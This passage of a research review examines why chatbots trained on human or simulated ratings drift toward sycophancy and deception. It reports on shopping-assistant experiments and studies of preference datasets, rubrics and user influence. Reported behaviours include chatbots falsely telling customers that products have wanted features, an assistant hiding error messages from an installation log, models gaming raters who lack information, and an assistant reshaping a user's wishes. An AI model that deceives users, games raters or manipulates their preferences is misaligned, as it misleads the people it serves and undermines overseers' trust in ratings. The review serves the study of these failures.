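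| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | On the spot | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With on-the-spot feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers got a product that did not meet their requirement, since only that outcome scores below zero. Nearly all of them were delighted with the service. Top marks on the rating scale required accurate information, but the simulated customer could not check accuracy. Satisfaction and true utility also diverged in the restaurant and course settings.

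In one example from the transcripts, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, and the list did not specify whether the cheapest set, at $953, could do so. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that all three sets could, and she bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told her that the feature was unspecified for that set and recommended one at $1,475 that had it.

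To test the claim about imperfect simulation, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted outcomes less accurately (see the row for the small world model). True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

Feedback given in hindsight can correct only for what the rater has learned by then. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. She bought it, learned that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. Her true utility was 0.81, and her feedback would not have trained the chatbot to mention the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, in which the simulated user sees the full information afterwards, and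 this narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true utility.

### A study with 200 people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on ratings given on the spot and one on ratings given with partial hindsight. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked about features and prices, and got replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

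| Measure | Trained on the spot | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The on-the-spot ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05 points, in favour of the one that left most buyers wanting to return their purchase. Once raters knew the outcome, the other chatbot scored more than a point higher.

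On-the-spot ratings still correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among those who used the other chatbot. People may be decent judges of advice when the adviser is honest with them. If so, training on their approval gradually makes that approval a less reliable measure of how good the advice is.

The study took participants about five minutes, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 had little to do with the passage of time. People's knowledge changed between the two ratings, and the fall fits the pattern expected from missing information.

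The statistical tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat participants as independent observations, even though everyone in a group of ten dealt with the same products and prepared replies. The comparison therefore rests on ten scenarios. The effects are large enough that they probably do not come from an unlucky choice of scenarios, but ten are too few to show much about how the size of the effect varies across kinds of purchase.

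### Drift without present bias

In the training experiments, the rater was a language model playing a customer. It paid no money and received no television, so it had no later consequences to discount. Training on its approval still produced a chatbot that pleased customers but served them badly. Human present bias is therefore not necessary for this kind of drift. A developer who sees approval rise while usefulness falls can't conclude from that alone that the raters were impatient.

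Llama-3.1-70B learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits of judgement, including a fondness for good news. But that would not explain why adding the outcome made such a difference, since the same model gave feedback in both conditions and only its knowledge of the purchase differed. Liang and colleagues also compared the model's choices with people's. In ten scenarios, they asked 30 participants each to choose between two shops, and the majority agreed with the model every time, though ten out of ten would happen one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were 74%.

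Human raters may still have present bias despite this result. A user who rates advice about her own life may both mispredict the outcome and care too little about it, and the shopping experiments do not measure how much each contributes to a poor rating.

The cause matters for the choice of remedy. A simulated outcome would correct the caterer's forecast if she had believed the praise, but she would learn nothing new from it if present bias was the cause. Watching a simulated bankruptcy might also offset her bias by making the later loss feel immediate, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

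### How far the results carry

The shopping task suits the method unusually well. The customer has one requirement, the answer is in a list, and she knows the outcome as soon as she opens the box, so a world model can simulate it easily. The outcome of leaving a job or confronting a sister is harder to simulate, because it depends on other people and may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for decisions with several stages. They also suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to the user, since people can value the same result differently.

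The task also rewards lying more than most tasks do. Customers could not look up a specification or read a review before buying, and training covered only one kind of conversation. The models were small and are now old. A larger model trained on many tasks, including some with answers a program can check, would be penalized more often for making things up.

In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up on the same trained models, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's information about the cheapest product and counted how often it told the customer that the product had the feature she wanted. When the information didn't specify whether the product had the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was absent, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the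 models internally treated as true. Those estimates stayed largely intact, so the chatbot had stopped reporting the information it had, more than it had become confused about the products.

The habit carried over to other tasks only weakly. The frequency of true but misleading statements rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping setting, but by only 7.9 points on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with a hundred kinds of assistant, and by 4.1 points on political questions. The smaller figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI judge counted the statements, and people who labelled the same kinds of statement often disagreed with one another.

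The evidence on sycophancy is thinner still. The experiments show a chatbot learning to oversell, but they provide almost no evidence that it learned to flatter. Liang and colleagues ran their shopping-trained models on a benchmark that measures how much answers shift when the user's stated preferences change (lower is better). Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before the shopping training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback. A rise of 0.015 on one model, reported without a margin of error, could easily be noise, and nearly all of the tendency was there before the shopping training. That training had rewarded false claims about products, not agreement with the customer's opinions.

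Simulated raters add a further uncertainty. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained in conversation with simulated users against one trained on single replies within real conversations. Only training with a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently produced an assistant that did as well or better. More encouragingly, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that imperfect simulated users can still teach an assistant useful behaviour that carries over to people. But it also reports that real participants answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, an effect its simple model of user impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. Simulating human impatience appears to be a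 research problem in itself.

### Earlier work on what raters miss

The idea that training exploits gaps in a rater's knowledge is older than *RLHS*. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied raters who see only part of what an AI has already done. In its example, an assistant installs software and leaves a log for the user to read. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If an installation fails and the log doesn't mention it, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid the failure or never attempted the installation.

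Suppose the user values a visible failure at −5, a hidden one at −6 because she dislikes being deceived, and no attempt at 0. If she thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability p, she values the log at −6p, which is higher than −5 when p is below 5/6. So even if she is 80% sure that the log hides a failure, she will value it at −4.8 and reward the assistant for hiding the failure rather than showing it.

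Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the AI gets better ratings and raters overestimate it by more. They also describe an opposite fault, "overjustification", in which the AI gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A chatbot that pads an answer with evidence of its diligence would be doing something similar.

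Their main theorem concerns cases where the same events always leave the same visible record. If training on unlimited ratings favours a policy (a way of behaving) that is not truly the best, and a truly best policy would not have scored highest on ratings, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one. The proof does not involve present bias, since it assumes that raters have accurate values and weigh the evidence by their beliefs, with some random error in their choices.

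Lang and colleagues proposed correcting for what raters can't see by modelling their beliefs about it. In four toy cases where ordinary training failed, this led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to recover what the user wanted, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Liang and colleagues later extended the concern from hidden events to future ones, and argued that the earlier analysis left out what users do with the advice. The two problems seem to overlap in their dishwasher example, since the customer never found out about the cheaper machine, even afterwards.

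In the best-known experiment with human raters, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They approved more of the outputs the models produced after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, although correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct rose from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs, and from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the two question-answering set-ups.

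Raters did not seem to save effort on the harder outputs, so present bias about their own work is unlikely to explain why they caught fewer errors. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgements, and raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. For the passages, they used the full three minutes with both models. The trained model's programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that people write, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

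Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since cast doubt on the explanation for this behaviour in the question-answering models. They found that the code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Neither model could tell a right answer from a wrong one, so training could reward little besides sounding convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents either.

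Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the code had truncated roughly a third of the problems. This fault is milder, and nobody has measured its effect.

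The failed replication weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it fits the idea that misleading answers score well because information is missing. Once the reward model could compare an answer with the passage, correct answers scored well. But missing information did not always lead to deception. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little and its accuracy stayed close to chance, but no longer fell as its reward rose.

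## The view that human preference data is a minor source of flattery

Both views so far assume that raters approve of the wrong reply, either on impulse or because they can't foresee its consequences. That explains sycophantic models only if raters make this mistake often enough for a reward model to learn it, and some researchers doubt that they do. These researchers argue that raters have only a weak preference for agreement, that much of the agreement raters reward is deserved, and that most of a model's sycophancy comes from other sources.

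The fullest statement of this view is *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). Anthropic had reported in 2023 that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Since users are often right, the Meta researchers tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They looked for both in three preference datasets, then measured two other possible sources of sycophancy.

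### Deserved and undeserved agreement

In one of the paper's examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and his tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts and lower the landlord's ratings with fake reviews. A chatbot can sympathise about the daughter and encourage an honest review without being sycophantic. If it also goes along with the fake reviews, it validates a plan it should have resisted, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call inappropriate agreement.

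They used a language model as a grader. It first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, contested, unsupported or invalid, with separate labels for matters of faith or values and for personal experiences that an outsider can't check. It then scores the reply's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), regardless of whether the user was right. The score and the validity label together determine a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement.

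To check the grader, three of the authors labelled 299 replies by hand, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of them (92%). In all 24 mismatches it flagged a reply that the majority had cleared, so it errs towards finding sycophancy. It also matched experts' agreed labels on 92 of 99 further examples that were not in its instructions.

Other AI graders agreed less well with the main grader, which flagged 42% of the replies, compared with 32% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same replies. When judging which of two replies was more agreeable, with ties allowed, any two graders gave the same answer only 54% to 61% of the time. By all three graders' labels, raters still leaned towards agreeable replies in every dataset. If such grading errors are random, they pull the measured lean towards zero, so the true lean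 may be somewhat larger than published.

### What raters chose

The datasets were HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers; votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which Meta collected from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one. The margin is the "more" column minus the "less" column, in percentage points. The published figures are rounded.

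| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. The margins are small on the narrower measure, inappropriate agreement, which was more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a user without good reason, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

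However, a reward model learns about agreement only from pairs that differ in it, so ties shrink the margin without weakening what the model learns. Excluding ties, raters picked the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, compared with a gap of 1 in the earlier example where 73% of users clicked on praise for the catering plan. Again excluding ties, raters picked the response with more inappropriate agreement 50% of the time in Community Alignment, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF, where the rate was almost as high as for agreement in general.

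These percentages don't isolate a preference for agreement either. The two responses in a pair differ in other ways, and in Chatbot Arena they usually come from different models. If the model that produces better writing also tends to agree more with users, it will win some votes because of its writing rather than its agreement.

The averages also combine very different kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
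|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about her own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The rows for valid claims support the view that raters often reward agreement where it is appropriate. The last row is much harder to reconcile with that view. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, the largest margin in the table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no margin of error for these rows and say only that each contains more than 100 comparisons. If a row had 100 comparisons and half were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The Arena figure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the −2.3 figure could easily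 be.

Margins also depended on how the user came across. When a Chatbot Arena user made a valid claim, the margin was +21.8 if she sounded defensive or eager for validation and +13.4 if she seemed open to criticism. When the claim was invalid and the user seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5, so voters slightly preferred the reply that agreed less, perhaps because people who ask to be corrected do want correction.

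### How the question is put

The contrast between datasets matters because a fixed human taste for flattery should show up in all of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotation protocols encouraged raters to play different roles.

Chatbot Arena visitors usually vote on answers to their own questions, and the paid workers behind HH-RLHF also rated replies in their own conversations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told workers seeking help to choose the "more helpful and honest" response, but mostly let them decide what helpfulness meant. Unlike Arena voters, these workers presumably invented many of their requests for the job, so they had less to gain from flattery, such as being told they were right in a made-up quarrel with a sister.

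From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin for agreeable replies grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This may be because HH-RLHF's paid workers became warier of agreement when a mistake could do harm, while Chatbot Arena's users, who were voting on replies about their own affairs, wanted more of it. But the kinds of claim probably changed along with the stakes, so the raters' roles may not fully explain the difference.

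Community Alignment asked annotators for more deliberate judgements. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe a training phase, attention tests and pay of $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators chose among four responses and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One preferred a reply about children "for its measured advice". Having to give a reason may discourage the impulsive choices that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

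The candidate responses differed too. Zhang and colleagues argue that a preference dataset can reveal only the tastes that its options allow people to express. Someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, can't show it by choosing between an apple and a banana. They found that 21 language models mostly expressed similar values in their answers, so for Community Alignment they instructed a model to write responses that represented diverse values. Responses can represent different values without differing in how readily they correct the user, and the grader scored 70% of these pairs as equally agreeable.

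The same problem affects every dataset here. If both replies to the caterer praise her plan, her choice between them can't show that she would have preferred a frank one. When two replies are equally agreeable, the rater may simply have had no frank reply to choose, so the tie isn't evidence that she was indifferent to flattery.

It is also unclear which feature of the protocol, if any, made Community Alignment different. Its conversations contain more claims about morals and about the user. Language doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the margin in the English-language part is just +0.7. But the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1 among American annotators, so even this dataset is not free of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three of whom helped build Community Alignment, did not show the same pairs to raters under different protocols. Until somebody does this,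 their advice to recruit representative raters and offer more varied responses is a reasonable guess.

### Warm words and accepted premises

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier study of personal advice, that raters rewarded some pleasing qualities and not others. They introduced a test called ELEPHANT, which treats sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image the user wants others to accept. They applied four of its measures to 1,404 requests for advice in existing preference datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS and 99 from UltraFeedback.

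Preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation, such as telling someone that her feelings are understandable, and more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions instead of instructions. The researchers found no significant difference in how often replies accepted the user's framing of the problem or recommended coping with a situation rather than changing it.

The eight models in the study were softer than people on every measure. They offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, against 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, against 60%. The preference data could help explain the models' warmth, but it showed no direct reward for accepting the user's framing. The models may have learned to do that in another part of training, or as a by-product of being warm.

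Cheng and colleagues instead conclude from the same numbers that preference datasets reward sycophancy and may pass it on. However, their measures don't record whether a kind reply is warranted, so kind words to a grieving user count the same as kind words about a ruinous plan. A later version of the study covered four datasets and found more social sycophancy in preferred replies, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small. Not all the preference labels came from people, since GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback.

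Readers feel the warmth of a reply at once, while the harm from an unchallenged premise comes later. A present-biased rater would therefore produce this pattern, but so would a rater who values kindness and would still value it a month later.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise when developers start training models on those preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with a user's stated opinions, and how it scored on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

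Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons of a model before and after preference training, by 4.2 points on average, and fell or stayed the same in the other five. The average change across all nine was only about +0.3 points. The earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had a far larger effect on the social measure, raising ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points. Readiness to abandon a correct answer was highest before either stage, at 59% to 78%.

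One of the largest later increases also came after preference training ended. OLMo 3's rate of siding with users' opinions rose from 82% to 93% during a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

This is better evidence for the view than the dataset margins are, because it concerns what models did. But raters could still be responsible, because frontier models that had already been trained on preferences wrote a good share of the example answers. Raters' tastes could have entered the examples that way, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. As a first check, they scored human preference data from Reddit and found that it looked less sycophantic than the models' own training data, but Reddit comments are a poor substitute for chatbot replies.

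To compare the training data, they recorded a model's internal activity when it agreed with users and when it disagreed, and treated the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. They then measured how strongly each item of training data activated that direction. The example answers scored about as high as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them, depending on the model. But in all three families the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data favoured whatever the direction measures.

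It is uncertain what the score measures. One of the highest-scoring items is a maths problem about a farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring items tend to include named people and cheerful words, neither of which is flattery.

### Rubrics and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested two sources of sycophancy that need no human rater. One is the rubric an AI judge uses to score answers. They chose 20 admirable values, such as empathy and courtesy, that seemed especially likely to favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but in the rubric for social harmony, Claude told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also prepared an opposing rubric for each value, which in the case of courtesy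 rewarded blunt honesty.

They then trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models. For each prompt, a model wrote eight answers, an AI judge scored them against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the agreeable rubrics showed inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposing rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 and was still growing.

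The effect is modest, considering how the researchers selected the values. A neutral rubric already gave a high rate, 37.89%, for reasons the experiment doesn't address, and the agreeable rubrics added only 2 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap went in either direction. A careless rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show how often real rubrics do.

The other source of flattery is information about the user in the chatbot's context. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional person. In one, a student has built a college application essay around a dubious statistic, and the deadline is three days away. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference.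 When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and maths separated the right profile from the message, the increase was 2.42 points.

All 14 models became more sycophantic with the profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. As the paper says, the averages probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because real users reveal themselves less clearly than invented ones and don't write messages to exploit their own profiles.

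The 2 points for human preferences describe labels in a dataset, while the 3 points for rubrics and 7 for profiles describe changes in what models did. Comparing these figures therefore does not show that raters matter least. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the labels, and a model trained on them might have changed by less than 2 points or by a good deal more.

A user profile brings out a readiness to agree that the model already has and may have learned from raters, so the profile's effect doesn't count against training as an explanation. The differences between models are stronger evidence for the view. Without any profile, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% of replies for one model to 47.88% for another. If their developers all used human ratings with a similar bias, other choices in training can evidently overcome that bias.

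### What the labels leave out

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. The risk is greatest when the reward model can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, because it would then score agreement highly whether or not the user was right. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a similar limitation, since it never received the passage it needed to check answers. How much a gap of 0.36 matters also depends on how strongly training optimizes for it.

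Besides agreement, a reader may immediately enjoy reassurance, a confident tone or a quick answer that spares her some effort, and the grader was not built to measure these. It also excluded every conversation in which the user made no claim. The study kept about 42,000 examples in total from samples of up to 50,000 per dataset. The analysis may therefore have left out someone who asks how to treat a rash and prefers the shorter, more soothing answer. The 1.5-point margin in Community Alignment does not show how raters in general respond to what feels good.

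Most importantly for present bias, none of these datasets includes a later judgement from the rater. The validity label records whether a claim holds up, not whether the rater would stand by her choice. If the caterer picks praise for her losing plan, the grader flags it as inappropriate whether she was present-biased, believed the praise or prefers encouragement.

Conversely, a user whose claim is valid may enjoy hearing so, but wish a week later that the chatbot had told her something she didn't already know. The grader would count that agreement as deserved.

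## The view that the on-the-spot preference is the one to serve

A user who wishes a week later that a chatbot had given her a different reply may still have been right in her first rating. Some economists doubt that a person's later opinion deserves more weight than her earlier one. Applied to chatbots, their argument is that comfort is a real benefit that an adult may knowingly choose, and that a developer who trains a chatbot to withhold it is acting on the developer's values rather than the user's.

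Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on Friday night how worried she should be about biopsy results that are due on Monday. Nothing she does over the weekend will change them. She gets two accurate replies, and she prefers the one that dwells on the good odds to the one that also goes through the bad outcomes. The reply she preferred gave her a better weekend, even if she says on Tuesday, after bad news, that she would rather have been prepared.

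O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion also gives that weekend full weight. It sets β to 1, which raises the weight on later benefits without lowering the weight on present ones, so it still favors praise if frankness would bring the caterer little benefit later.

People who hold this view don't have to defend lies. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make the underlying argument about economic policy in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, and they accept that some choices are mistakes. A household that picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same energy has made a mistake, because it surely wanted to pay less. The caterer made a similar mistake if she chose praise because she thought her plan covered the cost of staff, but not if she knew it didn't and wanted a kind word before facing the problem.

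### The search for a true preference

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. This approach is known as preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside each person who is merely hindered by human psychology. They argue that this agent has no known basis in psychology.

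They cite a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even for the same delivery time. The time of day someone chooses is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But we can't tell from this inconsistency whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice.

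Better reasoning might not show which preference to serve. Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then suppose that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, so he knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. Unless he has a formula for weighing one against the other, he may still find neither better overall. He can then follow his inclination, which still depends on the display, without making an error in reasoning. Similarly, a user with perfect self-control might want comfort on a bad evening and criticism on a good morning.

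This criticism applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model of platforms, in which the preferences of the reflective system 2 count as the user's real ones. Infante and colleagues doubt that system 2 has a complete set of preferences, since it evolved later and mainly helps system 1 with difficult problems. They find a two-system model more reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails.

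*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of purification, argues that the method needs no inner agent. The paper appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. A user who asks for the truth and then rewards flattery has conflicting attitudes, but she could resolve the conflict by giving up either one.

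In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They note that some people trust choices made in advance, which avoid lapses of self-control, while others think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Choices alone can't settle this disagreement, so their basic rule counts both kinds of choice.

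Bernheim and Rangel's rule and O'Donoghue and Rabin's criterion disagree only when two options are close enough for present bias to reverse the choice between them. In those cases the rule ranks neither of the caterer's replies above the other, while the criterion ranks the frank reply higher. For many replies, then, it makes no difference whether the advance choice or the on-the-spot choice has authority.

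O'Donoghue and Rabin expect their criterion to prevail, partly because it often gives the same answer as a stricter test based on a person's preferences at every date. The two tests differ on the caterer's single choice because she prefers frankness beforehand and praise at the time.

Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the disagreement by leaving out choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. A caterer who believed the praise would also be choosing under a misunderstanding. They also set aside choices addicts make when exposed to drug cues, citing evidence that repeated use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards. A developer would need comparable evidence about praise to discard ratings of it on that ground.

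Neither rule gives authority to what the caterer says a month afterwards. The long-run criterion uses the preferences people have before they choose, and Bernheim and Rangel count only choices. Nobody can choose a past conversation, so Bernheim and Rangel treat people's preferences about their own past as unknown. Anyone who wants to train a model on later judgements needs a separate argument for trusting those judgements.

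### Distortions in later judgements

Later judgements have faults too. One is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. If the catering business fails because a rival opens next door, the caterer may blame the chatbot for not predicting this. A model trained on such complaints might learn to attach warnings to everything. Rationalisation can instead lead her to judge the chatbot's encouragement too favourably, because once she has put her savings into the business, she has a motive to keep believing it was good advice.

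Fading memory can produce the opposite of present bias. Suppose frankness brings her only 3 later, instead of 6. Praise is then better in total, by 5 to 4. With β at 0.5, she would choose praise both in advance (2.5 to 2) and on the spot (5 to 2.5). A month later, she has half forgotten both the pleasure of praise and the small benefit that frankness gave her at the time. She now counts praise at 2.5 and frankness at 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and says that she should have had the frank reply. Training a model on that judgement would deprive people like her of praise that was worth more to them than frankness.

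A follow-up survey may distort her view further. Infante and colleagues describe "focusing illusions" in research on happiness, in which people judging their lives as a whole give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about. A survey about a chatbot's advice draws attention to the advice, and probably away from everything else that affected the business.

The developer must also decide when to ask. After six months the caterer may regret the praise, and after ten years she may think the failed business taught her the trade. The developer cannot tell from her answers which date to use.

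### Replies that change the person who judges

A reply can also change what the user wants, in which case the chatbot has partly caused her later approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward function (the rule by which a person scores outcomes) that can change over time and under the AI's influence. They compare eight standards for judging such an AI and find that each either tends to encourage undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

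In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could refuse, order the food, do nothing, or talk her out of her health worries and then order it.

The scores in the table are illustrative, with doing nothing set at zero. They cover the evening of the request and the months that follow. In the middle column, the hungry Alice scores the evening and the later Alice scores the months. In the last column, the later Alice scores both, judging by whatever outlook the response has left her with.

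| Response | Original Alice scores everything | Alice scores each period as she lives it | Later Alice scores everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 7 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 5 |
| Order the food | −5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | −2 |
| Soothe her worries, then order | −10 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 8 |

The assistant should refuse to order the food if it is judged by the original Alice's standard, but should order it if it is scored period by period. It should soothe her if it is judged in retrospect, because she ends up content once it has removed the concern she would have judged it by.

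Carroll and colleagues also propose "unambiguous desirability", under which a response is acceptable only if every version of Alice who could result would find it at least as good as doing nothing. The original Alice rejects both ordering and soothing, and an Alice without health worries would presumably reject the refusal. That leaves only doing nothing, so each of the four standards leads to a different response.

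The period-by-period result also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. If a second stretch of months goes like the first, soothing scores 7 and ordering 3. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases where a person's reward function can change once and never change back, a system that plans far enough ahead will change it if doing so leads to higher average reward. Planning less far ahead isn't reliably safer, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

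Some influence is welcome, as when a tutor or therapist changes what someone cares about. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome change or a disturbing one, depending on the situation they represent. The mathematics alone may therefore not be enough to identify the right standard.

Defenders of this view liken ordinary training on ratings to the retrospective standard, because raters judge a response after reading it. By then the response may have flattered them, impressed them with its authority or hidden something from them. A later judgement has the same weakness. A month's delay gives the influence time to wear off, but it may not, and in one experiment users kept beliefs that a chatbot had distorted. Only a judgement made before the conversation is free of the response's influence, and even that may have been shaped by earlier conversations.

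### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

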